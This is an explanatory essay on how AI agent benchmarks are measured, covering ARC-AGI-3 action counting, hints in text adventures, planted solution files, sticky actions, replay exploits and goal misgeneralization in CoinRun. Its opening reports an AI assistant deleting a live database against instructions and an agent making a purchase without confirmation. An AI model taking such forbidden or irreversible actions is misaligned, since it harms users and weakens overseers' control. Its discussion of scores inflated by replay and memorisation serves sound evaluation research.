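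Rabanser and colleagues list real cases where this difference mattered. An AI assistant made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. They score the severity of harmful actions separately from their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1% would still have a high average. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, though the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

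### What a second chance costs in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 lets agents undo moves and restart levels, but both count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as any command, move or input that affects the state of the game. The definition doesn't mention undo, but taking back a move clearly changes the game's state, so it counts. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) confirms that restarting a level counts as an ordinary action. The moves made before the restart stay in the total.

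Blind resampling is a poor strategy under this scoring because actions taken before a restart still count. A level's score is the human's action count divided by the agent's, with the result squared. If the human count is 20, an agent that loses after 15 actions, restarts and then solves the level in 20 has used 36 and scores about 31%. It would score 100% if the count began again at the restart. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human, when it could score at most around 4% on the level.

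The rules also limit whole-game restarts. Normally, two reset commands in a row start a new game, according to ARC Prize's instructions for developers. In ARC Prize's *Competition Mode*, a request to reset the game restarts only the current level, and an agent can open each game just once. Developers therefore can't play a game repeatedly and submit the best run.

It is less clear how restarts affected the human results. *ARC-AGI-3* says that human testers could restart a level at any time, and that some did so after finding the solution, to finish more efficiently. This would have improved their results only if the moves before the restart didn't count. In that case, the benchmark compares an agent's whole search with a human's second try, which makes the agent look worse than it should.

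*Memento 3* (2026) reports an agent that scored 100% on all 25 public games, with every action in failed attempts counted. Uncounted restarts therefore can't explain the result, but familiarity with the public games might.

Knowing when to give up is also a skill, but a harness can make that decision for the agent. In one setup in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the prompt forbids the agent to restart, and a script restarts the game whenever it is lost. This keeps the agent from throwing away a good position, but also from saving actions by restarting as soon as it sees that an attempt is hopeless.

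Agents can get uncounted retries in a way that does show ability. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes an agent that writes a program to imitate the game. The agent can try out a plan in that program and start over as often as it likes, and these moves don't count because they leave the real game unchanged. But the practice is only useful if the agent has worked out the rules correctly. When the environment supplies a save point, the agent gets the same benefit without having to work out the rules.

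### Has the agent learned, or only drawn again?

An agent that fails a task and then solves it may have worked out what went wrong, which is worth measuring, or it may only have got lucky on another draw from the same distribution. Both cases raise the share of tasks solved after several attempts.

To separate learning from the benefit of extra chances, an evaluator can run the same model on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, under two conditions. In one, the agent keeps a record of its earlier attempts. In the other, the harness erases the record after each attempt. If the agent does better on later attempts only when it has the record, it is learning from experience. If it does equally well without the record, the extra attempts only give it more chances to succeed.

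The version without memory is necessary because the change in success rate between attempts can mislead on its own. Suppose an agent without memory has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance on each of the rest. It solves 50% on the first attempt. If the evaluator then repeats only the failures, the agent solves 18% of them, because most are hard tasks. A second agent with the same starting ability might use its memory to solve 30% of them. Its success rate has dropped from 50% to 30%, but it has learned something, since it would have solved only 18% without memory.

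*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 20 new text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five times, or ten times if it was difficult, and the researchers compared their average scores at the start and end of the series.

| Model | Gain without memory of earlier games | Gain with a full record of them |
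|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 points | +16.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 points | +11.4 points |

Without memory, neither model improved. Opus 5's 5.1-point drop must come from chance or from harder games later in the series, since an agent that remembers nothing can't get worse with experience. Compared with the version without memory, the record added about 16.5 points for each model.

The same experiment shows how much a best-of-several score can add. Without memory, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points per game, but its best game in each series averaged 54.7, nearly 23 points higher, even though the agent learned nothing. With the full record, it averaged 48.0 points per game, and its best games averaged 63.3. The benefit of memory looks about half as large if one compares only the best games.

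Selection affects the human results too. Li and colleagues report that the top human's best score was 84.3, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 80.1. But they picked the top human separately for each game from 21 to 30 players, while the agent's score is an average over three series. The top-five human average was 75.1, below Opus 5.5.

What the agent stores also matters. One method in the study saved only the steps that had worked in successful games, and it produced small gains of 4.8 points for Kimi K3 and 0.7 for Opus 5. It differed from the full record in other ways, so this doesn't prove that leaving out failures limited the gains. Written lessons can also mislead the agent. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, an agent told itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

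An agent with memory can improve at a game that is identical each time by repeating the choices that scored well, without understanding why they worked. Li and colleagues therefore compared games that stayed the same with versions that changed the characters or layout but kept the underlying rule. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per game in the unchanged games and by 2.23 in the changed versions. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 respectively, so it carried over much more of what it learned. Some of the weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

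The memory may also contain information that the agent didn't find for itself. In a separate experiment on OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries. Kimi 2.5 succeeded on 50.8% of its ordinary attempts. This rose to 62.3% when it could retry with only pass-or-fail feedback, and to 72.7% when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. Using those explanations takes ability, but the simulated user wrote them with access to the benchmark's grading signals. To get similar help in real work, an agent would need someone who already knew what the right result looked like.

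## How much do signs and hints contribute?

The explanations Kimi 2.5 got before its retries were hints, meaning information an agent would otherwise have to find or work out. Most games and many software tools give hints on the first attempt too.

Hints give away different things, so they weaken different claims about the agent.

| What the hint gives away | Example | What the agent no longer has to show |
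|---|---|---|
| The goal | A professor at the start of a role-playing game sends the player on a quest. | That it can discover what counts as success |
| The next subgoal | Guards who block a road in *Pokémon Red* complain of thirst, so the player should bring them a drink. | That it can work out what to do next |
| The legal actions | A text game lists the commands it accepts. | That it can find out what is possible |
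| The state of the world | A signpost names the town at the far end of a road. | That it can explore and keep a map |
| Whether the last step was right | The words "It's super effective!" appear after a well-chosen attack. | That it can judge its own moves |

A single error message can give an agent several hints. Suppose an agent looks up a customer under the wrong number. If the reply is "Error", the agent learns only that the step failed. "No customer 1042" also shows that the number isn't in the database. "Customer numbers start with C, so try C-1042" provides the correct format and a specific number to try next. Two benchmarks with identical tasks could therefore produce different scores because the tools in one have more helpful error messages.

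People who play *Pokémon Red* meet the same thirsty guards, so that hint inflates a result only if someone claims the agent would also cope without it. Hints can also come from the harness, as with Joel Zhang's note to Gemini about the key, or from the task instructions, as in some tests of office work.

### Jericho's handicaps

Researchers who work on text adventures ran into this problem early. In these games, the player reads a description of a place and types a command such as "open mailbox". If a game knows 700 words, an agent could type about 240 billion different four-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. In 2020 Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues described Jericho, software that lets AI agents play text adventures, and listed five optional aids that make the games more manageable. They called these aids handicaps:

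- The game's random events turn out the same way every time.
- The agent can save the game and reload it.
- The agent gets the game's vocabulary and its command patterns, such as "put ___ in ___".
- The agent can read the game's internal record of where everything is.
- The software detects which commands would change something in the game, so the agent can choose from a list of valid ones.

The vocabulary, the internal record and the list of valid commands are all hints, while saving and fixed randomness are other kinds of help. The list is an especially powerful hint. Suppose 20 commands would change something in a room, one of them opens the way out, and the others do no harm. An agent picking at random from the list gets out after 20 tries on average, whereas one typing four random words would almost never get out.

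Hausknecht and colleagues stated which handicaps each of their agents used and encouraged other researchers to do the same. In their tests, an agent that chose from the list of valid commands outscored one that had to come up with its own. A reader who didn't know about this difference might credit the whole gap to a better method of play. Stating the handicaps lets readers compare agents that had the same help and treat other comparisons as confounded, but measuring how much each handicap added requires running the same agent with and without it.

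Lists of commands vary in how much they reveal. According to Epoch AI, the game benchmark BALROG gives models a description of the valid actions at every step, such as "north: move north". These descriptions show which commands exist, but the model still has to work out which would be useful at that moment.

### Twenty-five games, with and without the clues

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) used Jericho to test language models on 25 text adventures by Infocom, the best-known publisher of such games in the 1980s. The games can take people more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. Each model played every game both with and without the full text of InvisiClues, the official hint booklets, in its input. Each run lasted up to 500 steps.

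The booklets contain questions about each puzzle, with answers that become more explicit. For the control panel at the dam in *Zork I*, the first answer is that the player can turn a bolt, the second is that this takes a wrench, and the third is that the player must activate the panel.

The researchers marked checkpoints in each game for the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish. A model's progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints it reached, averaged over the 25 games. They didn't use the games' own points because those often reward exploration away from the main story.

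| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Games finished without clues | Games finished with clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |

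(The paper's summary table gives GPT-5 70.0% with clues.)

None of the 22 models finished a game without the clues. More time would not have made up for the missing clues. When the researchers let GPT-5 play for 800 steps instead of 500, its progress without clues rose by 3.4 points, about a tenth of what the clues added.

The booklets helped some models far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 made almost the same progress without clues, but Gemini was 23 points ahead with them. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost nothing. To benefit from a booklet, a model has to find the passage that fits its current situation and turn a cryptic answer into a command. A score with clues therefore also measures this ability, and subtracting a fixed bonus from it doesn't give the unaided score.

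GPT-5's gain of 33 points doesn't show how many puzzles it needed help with. In a game with ten checkpoints in a row, an agent stuck after the second might need only one hint to solve the rest by itself, which would raise its progress from 20% to 100%. Another agent might look up the answers to all eight remaining puzzles and get the same score. The models had the whole booklet from the start, so the scores can't distinguish these cases.

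Models also had some help in the condition without clues. Infocom packed printed material with its games, some of it essential for solving the puzzles, so the researchers gave every model that text. They also let the models return to any earlier step, which made a difference of more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models may also have known some hints already. The games are about 40 years old, and *Playing With AI* (2026), which tested six chatbots on *Zork I*, acknowledges that the models may have learned from descriptions or walkthroughs of that game. A model that remembers part of a walkthrough needs the booklet less, so the gap between the two conditions may understate how much clues would help in an unfamiliar game.

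Some failures had little to do with missing information. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just used, which were still in their input. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a shorter account by the same team, adds that all the leading models struggled in *Zork I*'s maze.

The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than these and may depend less on the booklets, so the results are better evidence of how hints affect scores than of what current models can do without them.

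### Agents often ignore the answer

Counting the hints in an environment can overstate how much they help, because agents don't use every hint. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) by planting complete solutions in three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has agents complete command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has them repair real programs, and AppWorld has them use simulated everyday apps such as email and calendars.

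In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task. They ran each task ten times and counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it interacted with the solution, which included just opening the file. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

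| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that interacted with it | Success rate without a planted solution | Success rate with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

The agent usually saw the answer file but did nothing with it. It opened the file in 37.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. If those runs had been a random selection and had all succeeded, the success rate would have risen to about 65%, but it rose only to 55.9%. Some of those runs must therefore have failed anyway, or the agent must have opened the file mostly on tasks it could already do.

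In AppWorld, the agent called the solution command in about one run in 200, so the command can account for at most half a point of the 2.6-point increase. The rest is probably chance. Another model, GLM-4.7, scored a point lower on AppWorld when the solution was available.

The researchers had a language model read the agents' reasoning in runs where the agents came across the solution but left it alone, and it found no case in which an agent expressed suspicion that the solution was a trap. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent didn't mention the solution at all. In one setup, a more obvious file name didn't make agents more likely to interact with the file. They interacted with a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and with one called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%.

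A model's written reasoning may omit some of what affects its choices, so training might still have made the agents somewhat reluctant to use a leaked answer. But on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 11% of runs at its low reasoning setting and 37% at its high one. That fits better with an agent that fails to notice the file's importance than with one that avoids it on purpose. It also suggests that models stronger than those in this study might use planted help more.

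How the agent got the information also made a big difference. In a follow-up on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 55.9% to 60.0% when a message prompted the agent, just after it came across the file, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. It rose to 76.3% when the researchers put the solution in the task instructions, and to 81.7% when they told the agent to find the file and run it. Compared with the original benchmark, having the solution in the folder added 11 points, and adding an instruction to run it brought the gain to 37. These two conditions would look the same on a checklist that recorded only whether the environment contained the solution.

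### Hints that fail or backfire

A hint may also have no effect because it is wrong. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, trained agents by trial and error in BabyAI, a simple grid world with instructions such as "go to the purple key". Every five steps, a language model suggested the next move. The suggestion appeared among the agent's observations, and the agent could learn to follow or ignore it. In a perfect-hint condition, the suggestions came instead from a planner that knew the best move.

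| Task | Success without hints | With a language model's hints | With perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object identified by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

Perfect hints added 22 points on the door task, so the agent could benefit from good advice. An evaluator who tested only the language model's hints might have concluded that hints make no difference there. In a sample of 30 of the language model's suggestions, 73% matched the best move.

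On the hardest task, agents with perfect hints still failed more than half the time, but they got hints on only one move in five. When the language model's hints came every ten steps instead of every five, success dropped from 29.5% to 18.9%. The study didn't test the agents without hints after training, so it doesn't show whether they had learned the task or had come to rely on the hints.

Hints can even make an agent do worse. Engländer and colleagues encrypted the planted solution in one version of their experiment and supplied instructions for decrypting it. The success rate was 37.9%, compared with 44.5% when there was no planted solution. They didn't establish why, but decrypting the solution may have taken effort that the agent needed for the task.

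Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Duels*, measured both effects of hints, good and bad. They had nine language models write 90 small interactive puzzles, each with a hint. Every model then played every puzzle from the same starting positions, with and without the hint. For each puzzle and player, the hint lift is

hint lift = (F − B) / n

where n is the number of starting positions, F is the number that the player solved only with the hint, and B is the number that it solved only without it. If a hint turns 20 failures out of 100 into successes and 8 successes into failures, the lift is 12 points. A lift of zero could mean that the hint changed nothing or that it did as much harm as good.

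After one revision of the puzzles, players solved 78.5% of them without hints, and hints raised the solve rate by an average of 13.4 points. But when the strongest models wrote the hints, the weakest players failed 17.7% of the puzzles they had solved without them. For the strongest players, that share was at most 3.1%, whichever model wrote the hints.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to how the strongest models wrote their hints. These models tended to describe the principle behind a puzzle and leave the player to work out the moves, whereas weaker models named the trap and the move that avoids it. Weak players who got an abstract hint often committed to a plan too early and failed after a median of 13 actions. Without the hint, they had solved the same puzzles by exploring slowly, in a median of 20 actions. A hint's value therefore depends on the agent as well as the hint's content, so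 a benchmark with one fixed set of hints may help some agents and hold others back.

### Finding the fewest hints an agent needs

An evaluator can learn more by adding hints one at a time than by giving the agent all of them or none. Suppose an agent in an imaginary text game has to drain a flooded mine. Before testing anyone, the evaluator writes five hints, each more revealing than the one before:

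1. The way out of the mine is under the water.
2. The pump in the engine room works, but its tank is empty.
3. You need to find oil for the pump.
4. The game accepts the command "pour oil into pump".
5. Here is every command needed to drain the mine, in order.

The evaluator then runs each agent ten times with no hints, ten times with hint 1, ten times with hints 1 and 2, and so on. Every run starts from the same saved position and has the same limit on actions. The evaluator has decided in advance to count an agent as able to do the task if it succeeds in at least eight runs out of ten.

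| Hints given | Agent A's successes | Agent B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 to 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Agent A needs no hints and agent B needs four. If both had received all the hints from the start, as the models in TextQuests did with the booklets, they would have scored the same. If neither had received any, agent B would have looked incapable, although it can drain the mine once it has the right information.

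Agent B made almost no progress until hint 4, which supplies the wording of a command. It may have understood the puzzle all along but kept phrasing the command in the wrong words, such as "fuel pump" or "fill tank". The evaluator can check this by giving it hint 4 alone. If it then succeeds nine times out of ten, it needed only that hint, and the earlier count of four made it look much more dependent on hints than it was. If it fails, it also needed at least some of the earlier hints.

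A method that needs fewer runs is to give out the hints during a single run, releasing the next one whenever the agent has gone 25 actions without progress. This is closer to how a person would use a clue booklet, but it confounds the effect of the hints with the effect of extra time. By the time agent B gets its fourth hint, it has had at least 100 more actions than an agent that solves the puzzle immediately, and it might have found the answer in that time without help. To test for this, the evaluator can let agent B play for equally long with no hints.

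The number of hints an agent needs only ranks it against other agents given the same list of hints. An agent that needs four hints isn't necessarily twice as dependent as one that needs two, because one hint may give away far more than another. If an agent fails even with all five hints, the evaluator should record the puzzle as unsolved, since a score of five would imply that the agent solved it. Hints can also make an agent do worse, so it is worth testing every hint level, even for an agent that succeeds without help. If agent A had dropped to 4 successes out of 10 with hints 1 and 2, a test that stopped at its first good result would have missed the drop.

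## When does a fixed route or layout take the place of skill?

The last of the five hints about the flooded mine lists every command in order. If the mine is the same on every run, an agent could type those commands without reading any of the game's replies. A game can also steer an agent without hints by closing off most of the wrong directions. An agent on a forced route doesn't have to decide where to go next. When a layout repeats, an agent can also reuse moves that worked before, even if it doesn't know why they worked.

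### Roads with few wrong turns

Suppose a route passes ten junctions with three exits each, and only one exit at each junction leads to the goal. An agent that picks exits at random has a 1 in 59,049 chance of choosing correctly every time. If roadblocks close both wrong exits at eight of the junctions, its chance rises to 1 in 9.

*Pokémon Red* has many roadblocks like these. Besides the thirsty guards, certain trees block the way until the player has a creature that can cut them down. The player can jump off ledges but can't climb back up. By placing these obstacles, the game's designers did much of the planning described in the "fail upwards" argument.

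But a route can be harder to follow than it looks. In *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), agents played the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, a later game, up to the first gym leader. Players have to return to earlier areas, choose between branching paths and keep track of goals that depend on one another, even though the 15 milestones seem to follow a line on a map.

The average human reached the end of this stretch in 1 hour 22 minutes. Five models played it with the same harness, and the fastest, Gemini 3 Flash, took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. No model got far without an elaborate harness.

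If the fixed route accounted for most of the progress, the models should have got further on their own. The times are weaker evidence, since slow responses and lost battles can also delay a run. Roadblocks determine which goal comes next, but the agent still has to find its way there, so they inflate claims about choosing goals much more than claims about navigation.

Even the order of goals isn't completely fixed in *Pokémon Red*. People who followed Opus 4.7's run noticed that it often entered a cave or building, left to do something else and came back later, which added a lot of travel. It left one dark tunnel to get a move that lights up caves, although its harness already marked the walkable squares. Better planning would have saved time, but a badge count doesn't reflect that.

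### Playing without looking at the screen

An open-loop replay is a fixed list of actions that a program carries out without looking at the environment's responses. It works if the environment always starts in the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way. The Atari games that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare learning agents met both conditions.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a method called the Brute, which exploits the lack of randomness in a game. The Brute stores every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It has to try a move only once at any given point in a sequence, because the same moves always produce the same result.

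In the game *Asterix*, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a well-known method that learns to choose moves from the screen image, averaged 3,501. In an earlier comparison with a different testing procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to tell the two kinds of agent apart. At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. Suppose an agent is following a fixed list of actions, and the next two are to walk left and then jump over a pit. If the game repeats "left" instead of jumping, the character walks into the pit, and the rest of the list is useless. When every action on a list differs from the one before it, the chance that the game carries out ten in a row as written is 0.75^10, or about 6%. An agent that watches the screen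 can see that it is still on the ground and try the jump again.

The researchers trained each method for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions, and averaged its scores over the last 100 games.

| Game | The Brute, ordinary game | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
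| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game. DQN lost at most 11%, and in two games it scored slightly higher. A third method, which learned from hand-designed features of the image, lost up to 19%. That might mean it relied a little on the games' predictability, or only that unreliable controls make a game harder. In *Freeway*, the Brute did very badly even without sticky actions, so a predictable game doesn't guarantee that a crude search will find a good list of actions.

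Some researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent wait a random number of steps before playing. This defeats a single memorised list of actions, but the game is predictable after the wait, so a program could store one list for each of the 31 possible waiting times. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute do well even under this rule. The documentation for Gymnasium, a software library that includes the Atari games, still warns that an agent could get top scores by memorising a sequence of actions, and lists sticky actions among the remedies.

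### A recording that scores 100%

A fixed series of moves can also win the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because nothing changes until the agent acts and the same moves produce the same result each time. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the developers use this property to test their software, by replaying recorded wins and losses and checking that the outcome is the same. ARC Prize also used it to show how little a public score can mean, by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize has since published 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing these games, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, so anyone could build a similar program.

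A program that replays only the moves of a successful attempt looks more efficient than a person who had to discover the solution first, so measuring action efficiency doesn't expose the replay.

ARC Prize tested the games with random play and, apart from the deliberately easy first levels, accepted only levels that a random player would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. This makes success by luck unlikely, but it doesn't prevent an agent from succeeding by replaying moves that are known to work.

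*ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for keeping public-set scores off the official leaderboard. The first is that nobody can verify that developers built their systems without using the public games, and the replay program shows how much such use could raise a score. The second is that the public games are easier than the private ones. That no longer seems true of the semi-private set, since ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than that set, but the first reason is sufficient by itself. A separate community leaderboard lists public-set results, which developers report themselves.

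Sticky actions would work poorly here because a randomly repeated move could ruin a puzzle and would waste actions that count against the agent. ARC Prize instead tests models on games they haven't seen, where replaying a recording of the public games doesn't help. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the semi-private games therefore can't come from this kind of replay. ARC Prize acknowledges that those games could leak to a limited extent during testing, and it bars developers from keeping the data.

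### Routes remembered from walkthroughs

A language model can also know a route before its first move, because its training data included descriptions of the game. One example is the tree on the east side of Cerulean City that helped the first Gemini run. Later Claude models remembered it too. According to people who followed the runs, those models also recalled roughly where the cave exits are, where to find the moves that clear obstacles, and the order of the main events.

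The same observers found that the models had little or no stored knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles. That fits with Opus 4.5 spending 112,000 steps among the switches of the Cinnabar Mansion. The reason is probably that one sentence can describe where an exit is, while the solution to a boulder puzzle is a long series of moves that makes sense only next to a picture.

Karten and colleagues argue that turning knowledge about Pokémon into a long series of good decisions is very different from retrieving a memorised answer. The puzzles support this, but the tree is a counterexample, since one remembered fact was worth a large part of the early game. This doesn't weaken the claim that Gemini can use what it knows, but it makes the run weaker evidence than it appeared that Gemini could explore an unfamiliar city.

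Remembered facts can also mislead. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In the coloured version of *Pokémon Red* that the models play, every roof in Cerulean City is blue, and every model at first mistook the Pokémon Center there for a shop.

The problem is worse in games that only resemble something familiar. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on ARC Prize's review of 160 ARC-AGI-3 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for classics such as *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. GPT-5.5 wasted actions in a game about key combinations because it treated the game as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

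An evaluator can't remove the walkthroughs from a trained model but can change the game's layout. If the tree stood on the west side of the city, a model relying on memory would go east, while one that explored would have a fair chance of finding the way out.

### New layouts under the same rules

Sticky actions keep an agent from relying on a fixed list of actions, but it can still memorise levels. Its actions may depend on what is on the screen, yet work only on screens it has seen before. Researchers can test for this by changing a game's layout while keeping its rules.

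Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Software can generate as many levels as needed. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested each agent on new ones. These are the results for the smaller of two neural networks.

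| Levels used in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% |

An evaluator who tested these agents only on their training levels would rank the agent trained on 100 levels first, although it did worst of the four on new levels. That agent still solved two thirds of the new levels, but the repeated layouts hid how often it would fail elsewhere. The larger network did no better on new levels after training on 100, but with 16,000 training levels it did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

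Cobbe and colleagues also found that replacing some of an agent's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels, so noise can discourage memorisation to some extent. But *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) argued that sticky actions address the problem only superficially, because the agent still meets nearly identical situations.

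"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and used it to imitate how agents are trained on Atari games. Agents played the same levels in the same order each time, and a failure sent them back to the first level. In most of the games, they became competent at the first several levels. When tested on random sequences of levels, however, they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

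Generating new levels doesn't ensure that an agent learns the intended skill if all the levels share a feature it can exploit. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right end, so an agent can collect it by running right, without learning to look for it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged monsters and crossed gaps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

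The success rate on its own can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. A coin in a random place often lies on the way to the right end, so an agent can collect many coins by accident. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 points may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

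Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere in a level. Both results suggest that the agents could have learned to collect coins, but the original layout did not require it.

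### What carries over from one game to the next

Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same kind of test to language-model agents that keep records of earlier games. Ten of its 20 text games are identical each time. The other ten are reshuffled, which changes their visible details but not their hidden rules.

The comparison of Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 came from a larger test in which seven models played the reshuffled games both with changing versions and with one version repeated ten times. All seven used the same open-source harness, OpenCode.

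| Model | Gain per game, same version repeated | Gain per game, version changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

As in CoinRun, the repeated layout gives a misleading ranking. Sonnet 5 improved fastest when it could play the same version repeatedly, but came sixth when the version changed. Qwen 3.8 Max went from last to first, though its figures cover only nine of the ten games. The top three models in the right-hand column are too close to rank with confidence after three trials per game, but Sonnet 5's drop of more than half is harder to attribute to chance.

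The later versions weren't simply easier. When the researchers erased Opus 5's memory between games, its scores fell slightly in both conditions, by 0.49 points per game with the same version and 0.41 with changing versions.

In one of the games, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. In one run, Opus 5 compared the dishes the king had accepted with those he had rejected, worked out a rule based on five features of the food, and repeatedly scored 100 by applying it to new menus. In another run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five games, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. That policy is close to an open-loop replay, but it didn't transfer because the menu changes, whereas the Atari games stay the same.

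A game about pleasing a series of bosses produced a similar contrast. Opus 5 had learned which items on a boss's desk went with which preferences, and it applied this to new bosses. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Li and colleagues picked these single runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often each behaviour occurs.

How fast people improved depends heavily on whether one counts only the best players or everyone. The best player in each game improved by 7.33 points per game on average, compared with 6.59 for the fastest-improving agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Across all participants, the average improvement was 2.72 points, and the average best score was 43.6, lower than that of all but one agent setup.

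The researchers didn't compare people's results on unchanged and changing versions, so it's unknown whether humans carry over more of what they learn than agents do. In the ten fixed games, people may have relied less on repetition. The top three players' action sequences in consecutive games had an average similarity of 0.54 (1 means identical), compared with 0.66 for Opus 5 across six ways of handling memory. After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best in the next game 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. However, the human figure comes from only 39 drops, and a new record is easier to set when the old one is low.

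The harness also affects what carries over. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about half as much per game when the versions changed as when the same version was repeated. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it gained 2.51 points per game with the version repeated and 2.71 with changing ones.

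## How much of the Pokémon results came from the software around the model?

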